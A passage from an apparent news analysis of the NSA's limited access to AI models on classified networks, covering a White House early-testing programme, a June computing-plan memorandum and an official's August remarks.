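Two things could limit demand on the classified networks. A simulated network need not contain secrets, so the NSA can run many tests elsewhere. In August the White House also told developers that it would exclude models with publicly available weights from the early-testing programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The article adds that Kosiba did not say whether the programme was fully running or whether any company had used it.

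Like the officials behind the May report, the anonymous sources may have stressed the cost to support a budget request. But spending on this scale would mean the NSA could get a lot of computing power somewhere. If most of it is outside the classified networks, analysts who need to use models on secret documents would gain little from it.

### What officials have said since May

The June memorandum required a computing plan by 3 September, but no public version is known. Kosiba's remarks on 27 August are the latest known public comments by a senior NSA official on the agency's access to AI models. No official statement has been found on whether the shortage reported in May persists.
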